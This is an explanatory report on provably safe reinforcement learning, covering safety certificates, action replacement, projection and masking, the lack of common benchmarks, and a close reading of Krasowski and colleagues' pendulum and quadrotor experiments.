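# Shared benchmarks for provably safe reinforcement learning, and the shortage of results on high-dimensional nonlinear systems

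## What provably safe reinforcement learning guarantees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Provably safe reinforcement learning guarantees that, under stated assumptions, the system never breaks a given safety rule, during training or in use. It does this by placing a check between the agent and the machine that lets through only verified actions. Researchers want it for cars, power grids and robots that work near people, where one bad action during training can do serious damage. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found no common benchmarks and few results on high-dimensional nonlinear systems. The state of such a system takes many continuous numbers to describe, and its response to an action is not simply proportional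 to the action.

A car driving towards a wall illustrates the basic terms. The state is the information needed to predict what happens next, here the distance to the wall and the speed, so the state dimension is two. The action is the acceleration, which the agent chooses every half second and which stays constant in between. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a neural network that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. The safety specification is the rule that the system must never break, here that the car must not hit the wall.

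An agent that learns by trial and error also tries bad actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalising unsafe actions does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them, since even a trained agent making its best decisions may choose one.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

The mildest remedy is to write safety into what the agent optimises. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, or give collisions a separate cost and cap it. The second option gives a constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write in essence as

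$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \gamma_r^h\, r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \gamma_c^h\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost, $\xi$ the limit, and the factors $\gamma$ give later steps less weight. The limit applies to an average. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred complies. The agent also discovers what is costly by incurring the cost, so training can be unsafe, especially at the start. In return these soft-constraint methods need no model of the system, and Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for them where an unsafe action does no major damage.

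A second family of methods bounds the probability of a violation. Könighofer and colleagues describe a check between agent and environment, which they call a shield. It accepts an action if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$. They also use a thought experiment to show how the total risk can still exceed the limit. Action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, action A is harmless, and the specification tolerates a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The shield can approve B before every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. An agent that takes B four times in a row reaches a bad state with probability $1-0.9^4$, about 34%. Rules that track the risks already taken avoid this problem, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

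In practice, probabilistic shields still prevent most safety violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielded agents committed only a few violations while training in a grid world with a slippery cliff above lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

A hard guarantee leaves no probability of a safety violation as long as its assumptions hold. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state it as a constraint on every state along every trajectory from every starting point of interest. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm is safe during training or only after convergence, and Sauté RL, whose cost constraint must hold with probability one, guarantees this only after convergence. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement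 Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to obtain a guarantee, verifying a policy for all possible states and safeguarding each action online. Krasowski and colleagues exclude methods that only verify a policy after learning, because these do not protect the learning itself. This report uses "provably safe" in their sense, to mean a hard guarantee during both training and use.

### The safety function and the induction argument

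The check is a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which returns 1 if it has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The actions that score 1 in a state form its provably safe action set, $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)$. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one, so this set is a subset of the truly safe actions. The more safe actions it leaves out, the more conservative the method is.

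Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Half a second later, the car would be 6.75 m from the wall and moving at 11 m/s. A check that only looks for a collision in the next state would allow this action. But stopping from 11 m/s takes $11^2/(2\cdot 5) = 12.1$ m, so the crash would already be unavoidable.

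A sound check has to establish that the car can still stop after the action. Half a second of acceleration $a$ changes the speed to $10+0.5a$ and leaves $7-0.125a$ metres to the wall, so the condition is

$$\frac{(10+0.5a)^2}{10} \le 7-0.125a , \qquad\text{or}\qquad a^2+45a+120 \le 0 .$$

Within the car's limits this holds for accelerations from −5 to about −2.85 m/s². That interval is the provably safe action set.

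The test relies on the set of states in which the distance $d$ is at least the stopping distance $v^2/10$. Full braking keeps the car in this set, because each metre driven reduces both $d$ and the stopping distance by one metre. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed action keeps the system inside. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function $h$ whose non-negative region is control-invariant and contains only states that the specification allows. For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ is a safety certificate. The paper's example is a five-dimensional car model on a race track, where the safe region shrinks away from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop.

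Safety over a whole run then follows by induction. A state is provably safe if the safety function accepts at least one action in it. The function accepts an action only if every possible next state satisfies the specification and is itself provably safe. (The last state of a finite episode only has to satisfy the specification.) If the system starts in a provably safe state, it therefore has an accepted action available there and in every state it reaches until the episode ends. The argument puts no condition on the policy, so the guarantee holds even if the network is untrained or badly trained, and it covers learning as well as use.

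To work out "every state that could follow", the safety function needs a conformant model. Such a model may simplify the system, but it must add enough disturbance for its possible behaviours to include everything the real system does. The disturbance must have a bound, because hard guarantees generally can't be given if, for example, a gust of wind may have any strength. The state must also be known to within a stated error.

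Each of these restricts the agent's actions. If the car's range finder can be wrong by 0.5 m, the check must use a distance of 11.5 m, and the gentlest braking it accepts changes from −2.85 to −3.36 m/s². With an error of 2 m, only full braking passes, and with any larger error, no action passes. A cautious model of the brakes can have the same effect. If the designer can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, the assumed stopping distance is 12.5 m and the check rejects the starting state, although the real car would stop in 10 m.

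A proof also covers only what the model contains. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly, and Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception module needs verifying too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based physical systems, also calls for fresh state estimates and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails. Checking the end of each half second is enough for the car because it only moves towards the wall, but in general a system could leave the safe set and return between two checks. Yun and colleagues rule this out by assuming known, sufficiently smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate. Designers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does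 not count as a violation.

### Replacement, projection and masking

When the agent proposes +2, the safety function returns 0, so the car needs another action. Krasowski and colleagues classify the field's methods by how they produce that action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a safeguard as a map from any action the policy may select to a safe one.

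Action replacement replaces the proposed action with a safe one that need not resemble it. The safe action can come from a failsafe controller, which for the car brakes fully at −5, or it can be drawn at random from the interval from −5 to −2.85. The failsafe version needs only one safe action, not a description of the full safe set, and it may be the only feasible choice when time is short.

Action projection moves the proposal to the nearest safe action, which means solving

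$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

When the agent proposes +2, projection gives −2.85, the closest safe action. This is on the edge of the safe interval, so it uses up the whole safety margin in one step. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that projecting to the boundary often left a small safe set for the next step. They also ran into small numerical errors. In the car example, the exact limit is −2.847, and rounding it to −2.84 is enough to break the condition.

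Action masking prevents the agent from choosing an unsafe action. If the car's actions were the whole numbers from −5 to +3, the mask would leave −5, −4 and −3 and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, so the agent could never propose +2. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full action range linearly onto the safe one. A raw output of +2 lies seven eighths of the way up the range from −5 to +3, so it becomes −3.12, the point seven eighths of the way up the safe interval. Outputs that were already safe also change, for example from −4 to −4.73. Their formula is for box-shaped action sets that share a centre. The car's two intervals have different centres, but in one dimension the scaled action still lands inside the safe interval. *X-Safe* (2026) instead masks the actions of robot arms with a correction that stays consistent with the policy's proposed direction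 of motion.

| Correction of +2 | Action executed | Half a second later | Safe actions then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement (failsafe) | −5 m/s² | 7.63 m away at 7.5 m/s | −5 to −2.13 |
| Projection | −2.85 m/s² | 7.36 m away at 8.6 m/s | −5 only |
| Masking (continuous) | −3.12 m/s² | 7.39 m away at 8.4 m/s | −5 to −4.64 |

All three methods keep the car from hitting the wall. They differ in which actions the agent can try next, and therefore in what it can learn. Replacement performed best on average in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments.

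### Ways to build a certificate

None of the corrections depends on how the safety function reaches its verdict. The car's certificate took a line of school physics. For other systems researchers use six main techniques, whose cost grows with the state dimension at very different rates:

- Model checking searches a finite model backwards from the unsafe states and marks every state from which the environment can force a violation.
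- Theorem proving derives safety as a theorem in a formal logic that can describe both continuous motion and discrete decisions.
- Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, usually on a grid of states, the largest margin from the forbidden states that any controller could maintain, and with it the largest possible safe set.
- Set-based reachability pushes a whole set of states forward through the model, under all allowed disturbances, and compares the resulting reachable set with the specification.
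- A control barrier function is a certificate $h$ with a limit on how fast it may fall, $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increasing, so that the system must slow its approach as it nears the boundary.
- Predictive control searches online for a sequence of actions that ends in a set already known to be safe, and keeps the previous sequence as a backup if the search fails.

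Two valid techniques can differ on whether to permit the same action. With the barrier condition and $\alpha(h)=h$, the car at 12 m and 10 m/s has $h=2$ and $\dot h = -10-2a$, so the condition permits only $a \le -4$. The stopping test permits anything up to −2.85. Both keep the car safe, but the barrier condition leaves the agent roughly half the range of accelerations that the stopping test does.

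Methods can be compared fairly only if these choices are the same for each. A benchmark fixes the task, the model with its disturbance bounds, the safety specification, the metrics and the baseline methods, and changes only the method under study. Without a benchmark, one research group could assume braking of 5 m/s² and demonstrate a working agent from 12 m, while another assumed 4 m/s² and found no provably safe action, and the difference wouldn't show whether projection beats replacement. Krasowski and colleagues note that fair comparison is also hard because it needs a safety function that different kinds of method can all use efficiently, and what counts as safe usually depends on the application.

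## The tasks used in published work, and the case for common benchmarks

Krasowski and colleagues searched Scopus and IEEE Xplore for English-language papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title or abstract. The title also had to contain "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". This gave 620 unique papers. Screening by title and abstract cut these to 160, and a close reading left 47 that met their definition of provably safe reinforcement learning. The search could have missed papers whose titles mentioned only barrier functions or constraints. The count is also slightly high because it includes some methods that assume unbounded disturbances but would be provably safe with a bound.

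Of the 47 papers, 27 address a single application, including 12 on driving and 6 on power systems. The other 20 propose general methods, which could be tested on any task. The table below counts these 20 papers by task. A paper with two tasks appears in two rows.

| Task | Papers | State dimension | How the papers verified safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 5 | 10 to 12 | Set-based reachability (4), predictive control (1) |
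| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 2 or more | Theorem proving (2), model checking (1), control barrier function (1) |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | Control-invariant set, control barrier function, predictive control (1 each) |
| Grid world | 3 | Finite set of cells | Model checking, theorem proving, constraints on actions (1 each) |
| Cart-pole | 2 | 4 | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, predictive control (1 each) |
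| Quadrotor moving only up and down | 2 | 2 | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability (2) |
| Mobile robot | 2 | 3 or more | Set-based reachability (2) |
| Robot arm | 2 | 2 per joint | Constraints on actions, control barrier function (1 each) |
| Small linear system | 2 | 2 | Predictive control, control barrier function (1 each) |

A bicycle model, highway driving and a reach-avoid task (get to a goal without entering a forbidden region) each appear in one paper. Krasowski and colleagues give state dimensions only for the two tasks in their own experiment. Their pendulum has two state variables, angle and angular velocity. Their quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and has six: two positions, two velocities, the tilt and the tilt rate. Most of the other dimensions in the table come from the usual textbook models, and individual papers may use a few more or fewer.

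The tasks overlap less than they appear to in the table. Twelve of the 20 papers use only one kind of task. Only one pair of papers shares more than one task, and both are by Selim and colleagues, who tested two versions of their method on a quadrotor and a mobile robot.

The choice of task also tends to depend on the proof technique. All four general methods that rely on set-based reachability are tested on a quadrotor flying in three dimensions. The seven that rely on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, model checking or theorem proving are instead tested on vertical quadrotors, cart-poles, cruise control and grid worlds, where those techniques are computationally feasible. So when two methods have different results, they have usually also been tested on problems of different difficulty.

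Seven of the 20 papers use a large system, either a three-dimensional quadrotor or a robot arm, but some of these results carry restrictions. Pham and colleagues (2018) need a linear model and linear constraints for their arm. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) approximate the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to data. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a hard guarantee then cannot be proved unless one assumes a bounded disturbance instead.

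### What common benchmarks would add

Krasowski and colleagues call common benchmarks necessary for evaluating new methods. They argue that benchmarks would make research more comparable, make it easier for newcomers to start, and provide more evidence for choosing a method. They also want replacement, projection and masking compared on harder tasks, because they do not know whether their findings extend beyond the pendulum and the planar quadrotor.

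The cruise-control papers illustrate the problem of comparability. In this task a car follows another at a safe distance, and the four papers between them cover all three corrections, so they look like a ready-made comparison. But they differ in almost everything else:

- Könighofer and colleagues (2020) replaced actions in a model with finitely many states and actions, verified safety by model checking, and penalised the agent for unsafe proposals.
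- Cheng and colleagues (2019) projected continuous actions with a control barrier function and trained the agent on the corrected action.
- Fulton and Platzer (2018 and 2019) masked a finite list of actions in a continuous state space, relied on theorem proving, and used no penalty.

If one of these agents followed the car in front more closely than the others without hitting it, nobody could tell from the published numbers whether the cause was the correction, the certificate, the coarseness of the actions or the training signal.

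Comparing two methods within one paper helps only if everything else stays the same. Krasowski and colleagues describe two papers on driving that compare masking with projection. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) observed that masking converged slightly faster, and Wang (2022) found that the masked agent was worse at reaching its goal. Wang's masked agent had only three actions, while the projected one had a continuous range, and Krasowski and colleagues suspect that this may explain the gap. The two papers also measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

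Common benchmarks could help newcomers by reducing the work required before the first training run. A researcher has to write down a model, bound its disturbances, state the specification formally and build a certificate, and each step takes verification expertise that many people in machine learning lack. A benchmark that supplied these parts would let them study a new correction without first becoming experts in reachability analysis. It would also let verification researchers test a new certificate with a standard agent. A benchmark that supplied only a simulator and a reward function would leave newcomers with most of the work.

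Practitioners currently have little evidence to help them choose a method. Krasowski and colleagues recommend action replacement based on two stabilisation tasks, and they say that more substantial claims need further research. In both tasks the agent earns the most reward at the centre of the safe region, so the goals of safety and performance align. In many real tasks they conflict. For example, a race car gains time by driving close to the edge of the track.

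This difference can change which method looks best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two remedies for a training problem that projection causes. One did better on the three tasks where safety and performance mostly agree, and the other on a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. Tests on stabilisation alone would have favoured the wrong remedy for navigation. A common benchmark made up of pendulums and hovering quadrotors would have the same limitation, however carefully its designers fixed the details. Krasowski and colleagues also complain that existing papers mostly use stabilisation and reach-avoid specifications, while real rules, such as waiting at a red light, are more complex.

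### Whether safety is too specific to share

Krasowski and colleagues admit two difficulties with common benchmarks: safety depends on the application, and different kinds of methods need a safety function they can share.

The definition of safety depends on the application. In an energy management task that Markgraf and colleagues use, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump, and safety means keeping the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 degrees and two other quantities within their own limits. In the quadrotor task of Yun and colleagues, safety means staying below a ceiling of 3 m. These two agents cannot be ranked by safety because there is no common scale. Even within driving, one team may count every collision while another counts only those its own car causes.

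This rules out a single ranking of methods across all applications. Researchers can still compare two methods on the same building or under the same ceiling, because a benchmark fixes the specification along with the task. A benchmark therefore needs several families of tasks, each with a formal specification, and should report results for each family separately. Some families may deserve their own benchmark. The 12 application-specific driving papers in the survey would have been enough for one, provided its designers decided which collisions count.

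The shared safety function is the harder problem, because the three corrections require different things from it. Replacement with a failsafe controller requires a yes or no for the proposed action and one safe alternative, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of actions. Projection requires the safe actions to be expressed as explicit constraints, $f_i(\tilde a, s)\le 0$ for $i=1,\dots,n$, that an optimiser can handle quickly. Masking requires a description of a large part of the safe set in every state. If the set of actions is finite, this means checking each one, so the computation grows in proportion to their number.

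In the example of the car and the wall, the safe actions formed an interval, which all three corrections can use, so none of this mattered. With several actuators, the safe actions form a region in several dimensions, possibly of awkward shape, and a format that suits one correction may handicap another. A benchmark that supplied only a yes-or-no check would suit replacement but would not provide the constraints that projection needs. One that supplied only a box inside the safe region would make masking simple but would prevent every method from using safe actions outside the box.

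Krasowski and colleagues constructed a safety function that all three corrections could use for their pendulum and planar quadrotor. It depended on a conversion step that they say takes too much computation for higher-dimensional systems. These are also the systems on which the field has the least evidence.

Supplying the certificate in every task would also have a drawback. Yun and colleagues propose enlarging the safe region by learning the backup policy that returns the system to a small region already known to be safe. If a benchmark fixed the safe region, it could not measure the main advantage of their method.

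A benchmark could deal with both points by having two kinds of task. Small tasks would come with a certificate in a form that every correction can use, which isolates the effect of the correction. Larger tasks would fix the model, the disturbance bounds and the specification, and each team would supply its own certificate. Results on the larger tasks could show that one complete system works better than another, but not which part is responsible. These difficulties limit what a common benchmark can show, but there is still good reason to have one.

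### Tasks in five papers from 2025 and 2026

The next table lists five recent papers on provable safety and shielding, which give some idea of whether practice has changed since the survey. They were picked by hand, without a systematic search, so the counts describe only these papers and can't be used to estimate a share of the field. Two of the five fall short of a hard guarantee. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) bounds only the expected cost, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) bounds the probability of a violation. They are included because they show which tasks researchers in neighbouring areas choose.

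In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require zero violations. They claim a valid guarantee for one of their two safety filters, which uses simulation to check whether the robot can still stop. The other filter relies on a neural network's estimate of safety and has no formal guarantee.

| Paper | Guarantee | Tasks (state dimension) | Source of the tasks |
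|---|---|---|---|
| Markgraf and colleagues | Hard | Pendulum (2), planar quadrotor (6), navigation (4), energy management (3) | Adapted from a public pendulum task and from earlier papers |
| Oh and colleagues | Hard, for one of two filters | Car Goal, Car Circle (not stated) | Shared suite, Safety Gymnasium |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Expected cost | Car Goal, Car Circle, Point Goal, Point Circle, Half Cheetah, Hopper (not stated) | Shared suite, Safety Gymnasium |
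| Goodall and Belardinelli | Probabilistic | Cart-pole (4 in the usual model), among others | Classic control problem |
| Yun and colleagues | Hard | Lane-keeping (3), quadrotor loop (10) | Own, with the loop inspired by an earlier paper |

Safety Gymnasium is a public collection of simulated robot tasks that records rule violations as costs. Two of the five papers use it, and they are the only two in the table that share named tasks, Car Goal and Car Circle. None of the other papers uses Goodall and Belardinelli's cart-pole. The three papers that claim a hard guarantee have no task in common. Markgraf et al. and Yun et al. both fly a quadrotor, but one task is hovering in a vertical plane, with six state variables, and the other is a full loop in three dimensions, with ten.

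Even the one overlapping task, Car Goal, is only partly the same. In it, a small wheeled robot drives to a target. Oh and colleagues surround it with a wall, place four pillars at fixed positions, and treat any collision with a pillar as a failure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use areas called hazards as obstacles and set a cost limit of 5, which the agent has to respect only on average. An agent could meet this limit and still fail Oh and colleagues' requirement in its first episode. The returns are not comparable either, since the obstacles differ.

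The pendulum provides an even closer test, because it recurs within one research community. Markgraf and colleagues use a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, as Krasowski and colleagues did, and the two papers have three authors in common. Yet the survey limits the pendulum's control input to 30, while the later paper limits it to 8. To hold a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $l$ still at an angle $\theta$ from upright, the input has to balance gravity, which requires

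$$|a|_{\max} \ge m\,g\,l\,\sin\theta .$$

For a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, the right-hand side never exceeds 9.81. A limit of 30 is therefore enough to hold the pendulum at any angle, while a limit of 8 can hold it only up to about 55 degrees. A tighter limit can only shrink the largest possible safe set, so the agent in the later paper may have less room to explore.

The quadrotors differ as well. The survey's version takes a thrust and a tilt command, the later one takes two independent thrusts, and the two papers define the reward differently. These changes may all be sensible for each paper's purpose, but they prevent a direct comparison of the results, even though the tasks have the same names and much the same equations.

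State dimensions also need to be compared with care. Oh and colleagues note that Safety Gymnasium has more than 40 continuous observation dimensions and provides no information about the system dynamics. That figure can't be compared directly with the ten dimensions of Yun and colleagues' quadrotor, because an observation is what the policy receives, and it may contain many numbers that aren't used in the safety argument. In the energy management task of Markgraf and colleagues, the policy receives 23 numbers, most of them values and forecasts of weather, solar power, demand and prices, but the state has only three variables, and the safety limits apply to those. Their navigation task has four state variables in its equations, two positions and two velocities, but only two in the paper's comparison of computing times. A benchmark would need to report both observation and state dimensions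 under a fixed definition before anyone could say how far methods have scaled.

Researchers who use a shared suite do get some of the benefits that Krasowski and colleagues expected. Oh and colleagues ran one of their comparison methods exactly as Safety Gymnasium supplies it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took the recommended settings for five comparison methods from Omnisafe, a public software library. Neither team had to tune these methods, which removes one common source of unfair comparison. But all the comparison methods were ordinary or cost-limited learners, and the suite gave neither team a method with a hard guarantee to compare against.

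Yun and colleagues came closer to such a comparison without a suite, by running two earlier provably safe methods on their own two tasks. One of these, model predictive shielding, also appears in the survey, where Bastani (2021) tested it on a bicycle model and a cart-pole. Yun and colleagues gave it a longer time to recover than their own method had, so the comparison was not obviously biased against it. Readers can compare these methods directly on the same tasks, which they cannot do for most of the 20 general papers in the survey. However, the team proposing the new method chose the tasks and set up the competing methods, and the next team to propose a method will have to repeat this work.

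## Comparing methods under one shared safety certificate

If each method uses its own certificate, a difference in reward may come from the certificate rather than the correction. The car's stopping test, for instance, leaves an agent about twice as much room as the barrier condition, so a correction paired with the stopping test could do better for that reason alone. Krasowski and colleagues therefore gave replacement, projection and masking the same control-invariant set, and varied only the correction and what the agent learned from it.

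### The tasks and the safety test

The agent has to keep a pendulum upright or hold a planar quadrotor at a height of 1 m. The pendulum has one input. The quadrotor has two, a thrust $a_1$ within 1.5 units of the hovering value and a tilt command $a_2$ of up to 15 degrees either way. With $x$ and $z$ for its position and $\theta$ for its tilt, it obeys

$$\ddot x = a_1 k\sin\theta + w_1,\qquad \ddot z = -g + a_1 k\cos\theta + w_2,\qquad \ddot\theta = -d_0\theta - d_1\dot\theta + n_0 a_2 ,$$

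where $k$, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $n_0$ are constants. The disturbances $w_1$ and $w_2$ take random values of up to 0.1 m/s² in either direction.

Krasowski et al. linearised these equations at hover. The linear version omits the loss of lift when a quadrotor tilts. With the published constants, the steepest tilt the agent can hold is about 12 degrees, which reduces lift by about 0.2 m/s², twice the largest disturbance. Linearisation makes the harder of the two tasks a linear control problem with six state variables, so its results provide little evidence about strongly nonlinear flight.

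For each task, an algorithm by Schäfer and colleagues (2023) produced a control-invariant set and a controller that keeps the system inside it. This controller also served as the failsafe. The team then rewrote the set as a list of linear inequalities, $Cs \le q$, which requires too much computation in higher dimensions.

To check an action, the safety function computes all states that the system could reach by the next time step. It encloses them in a zonotope, a set with a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are directions in which the state may deviate:

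$$\{\,c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1\,\}.$$

The zonotope lies inside the safe set if its worst point satisfies every inequality. For row $C_i$, the worst point has each $\beta_j$ at +1 or −1, whichever makes $C_i G\beta$ larger, so the deviations add $\sum_j |C_i g_j|$, where $g_j$ is column $j$ of $G$. The whole test is therefore

$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \le q .$$

Suppose one inequality requires the height plus half the climbing speed to stay below 2. If the predicted centre has height 1.6 and climbing speed 0.4, this sum is 1.8. A single possible deviation of 0.05 in height and 0.1 in speed adds 0.1. The total is 1.9, so the action satisfies this inequality.

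In both tasks, the centre $c$ depends linearly on the action, so the test also gives linear limits on the action. All three corrections could therefore use the test, although masking was restricted to a box inside the limits.

The team trained agents with five algorithm variants, using ten random seeds for each configuration. TD3 and SAC choose continuous actions, and DQN chooses from a finite list. All three are off-policy, which means they also learn from stored experience produced by older policies. PPO, which the team ran in continuous and discrete versions, is on-policy and learns only from its latest policy's experience. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

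### Four ways to learn from a corrected action

After a correction, the proposed action and the executed action differ, and the designer has to decide which one the agent learns from. The record of one step, called a learning tuple, contains the state, an action, the next state and a reward. The next state is always the one that really followed. For a car that proposes +2 and has it projected to −2.85, the four options are:

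| Learning tuple | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +2 | Reward earned by −2.85 |
| Adaption penalty | +2 | Reward earned by −2.85, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | −2.85 | Reward earned by −2.85 |
| Both | +2 in one record, −2.85 in another | With the penalty in the first, without it in the second |

The naive tuple suits on-policy algorithms because +2 came from the current policy, but it credits +2 with a result that −2.85 produced. The safe action tuple credits the right action, but the policy might almost never have chosen −2.85 itself, which conflicts with what an on-policy algorithm assumes. It also doesn't teach the agent that proposing +2 was a mistake. The penalty teaches the agent this and keeps the policy's own action in the tuple.

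Some combinations of safety method and training tuple make no sense. Discrete masking never changes an action, so the "naive" and "safe action" tuples are identical. A failsafe controller may brake at a value outside a discrete agent's action set, so the team left out the "safe action" and "both" tuples for failsafe replacement.

### Results on the quadrotor

No agent with a safe method violated the specification, while the unprotected agents violated it during training, even after convergence. The first result already follows from the proof, so it mainly confirms that the implementation was correct and can't be used to rank the corrections.

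Krasowski and colleagues rank the methods by reward during training with the naive tuple, averaged over the five algorithm variants. Random replacement ranked first and needed fewer interventions than projection. Fewer interventions generally accompanied higher reward. The safe agents started with higher rewards than the unprotected ones and converged about as fast or faster. The methods differed less clearly on the pendulum, so the team treats the quadrotor as the main comparison.

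The appendix reports how the trained quadrotor agents performed over 30 further episodes. The table below gives the mean reward with the naive tuple for three of the algorithm variants, with the intervention rate in brackets. The published reward formula gives values between 0 and 1, but the rewards in the appendix are all negative, so they are presumably on a shifted scale where 0 is the best possible value.

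| Algorithm | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection | Masking | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.27 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.47) | −0.43 (0.57) | −0.86 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.34 (0.41) | −0.34 (0.46) | −0.25 (0.28) | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.26 (0.05) | −0.25 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.03) | −0.90 |

A different safe method does best in each row. Averaged over the three rows, random replacement is best at −0.24, and the other three methods are between −0.28 and −0.30. Random replacement's lead comes from discrete PPO. Over the two continuous rows, random replacement, projection and masking are within 0.02 of each other. Even for discrete PPO, the standard deviations across episodes are about 0.15, larger than the 0.12 gap between random replacement and masking.

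The ranking also depends on the replacement rule. Failsafe replacement does worse than random replacement in two of the three rows. It also does worse with SAC, where it scores −0.21 against −0.15 for random replacement and is slightly behind projection at −0.20. But Krasowski and colleagues call the effect of the replacement rule an open question, especially on more complex tasks, and cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which failsafe replacement beat random replacement.

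Replacement has a clearer advantage over projection in how often the safety function intervenes. With SAC, random replacement changed 5% of the actions and projection 52%. The way the two corrections assign rewards offers a likely explanation. Suppose that −2.85 is the best safe acceleration for the car. Under projection, a proposal of +2 earns exactly as much as a proposal of −2.85, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing +2. Under random replacement, +2 earns the average over all safe actions,

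$$r(s,\text{unsafe}) = \sum_{\tilde a \text{ safe}} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)\, r(s,\tilde a),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the probability of drawing each replacement. This average is lower than the reward for the best safe action, so the agent gains by proposing that action itself. Replacement thus has a mild penalty built in.

If this explanation is right, an explicit penalty should help projection in particular. The team found that the adaption penalty gave the best average reward and the fewest interventions for both corrections, and that it mattered most for projection. With projection, the penalty raised discrete PPO's reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut its intervention rate from 0.46 to 0.02. Pairing four algorithms (TD3, SAC and two versions of PPO) with random replacement, failsafe replacement and projection gives twelve combinations. The penalty raised the reward in eight of them, lowered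 it in three and made no difference in one.

With projection, the safe action tuple lowered the reward of both PPO versions to −0.44 but raised TD3's from −0.25 to −0.21 and SAC's from −0.20 to −0.19. With random replacement, it lowered discrete PPO's reward from −0.13 to −0.42, and the safety function replaced 82% of that algorithm's actions. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible, and the safe action tuple only with off-policy algorithms.

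They recommend against projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller. Projection intervened frequently, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. An earlier solution or the failsafe controller then has to take over, so the projection method partly relies on replacement.

### Two problems with the result for masking

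The intervention rate does not measure the same thing for all three corrections. For replacement and projection, it is the share of steps in which the safety function changed the action. For masking, it compares the average volume of the safe action set during an episode with its volume at the hovering point. The paper gives this as the ratio

$$\frac{V_{\text{episode}}}{V_{\text{equilibrium}}} .$$

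An agent that hovers perfectly should score 1 on this ratio, but the masked TD3 agent scores 0.03 despite having the best reward in its row. The appendix therefore probably reports one minus the ratio. In that case, 0.03 means the safe set was on average 3% smaller than at hover.

In either version, the number can't be compared with a share of steps. A masked agent could score 0.5 even if its policy would never have selected an action outside the reduced set. Counting changed actions instead would give continuous masking a score close to 100%, because it rescales every output whenever the safe set is smaller than the full range. Intervention rates can therefore be compared between replacement and projection, but not with masking.

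The other problem concerns the reward. Restricting continuous masking to boxes with the same centre as the full action range can remove many safe actions. In the car example, at 15 m from the wall and 10 m/s, every acceleration from −5 to 0 m/s² is safe. The full range runs from −5 to +3 m/s², centred at −1, so the largest safe interval with the same centre runs from −2 to 0. The masked agent cannot brake harder than −2 m/s² and loses three fifths of its safe range. At 12 m, the centre is unsafe, so no such interval exists.

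Replacement and projection can use the whole safe set, while masking is limited to a box inside it, so in practice the masked agent did not have the same certificate. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the box can make masking conservative, and report that masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. These results count against one simple form of masking, but they don't show how a mask that fits the safe set more closely would perform.

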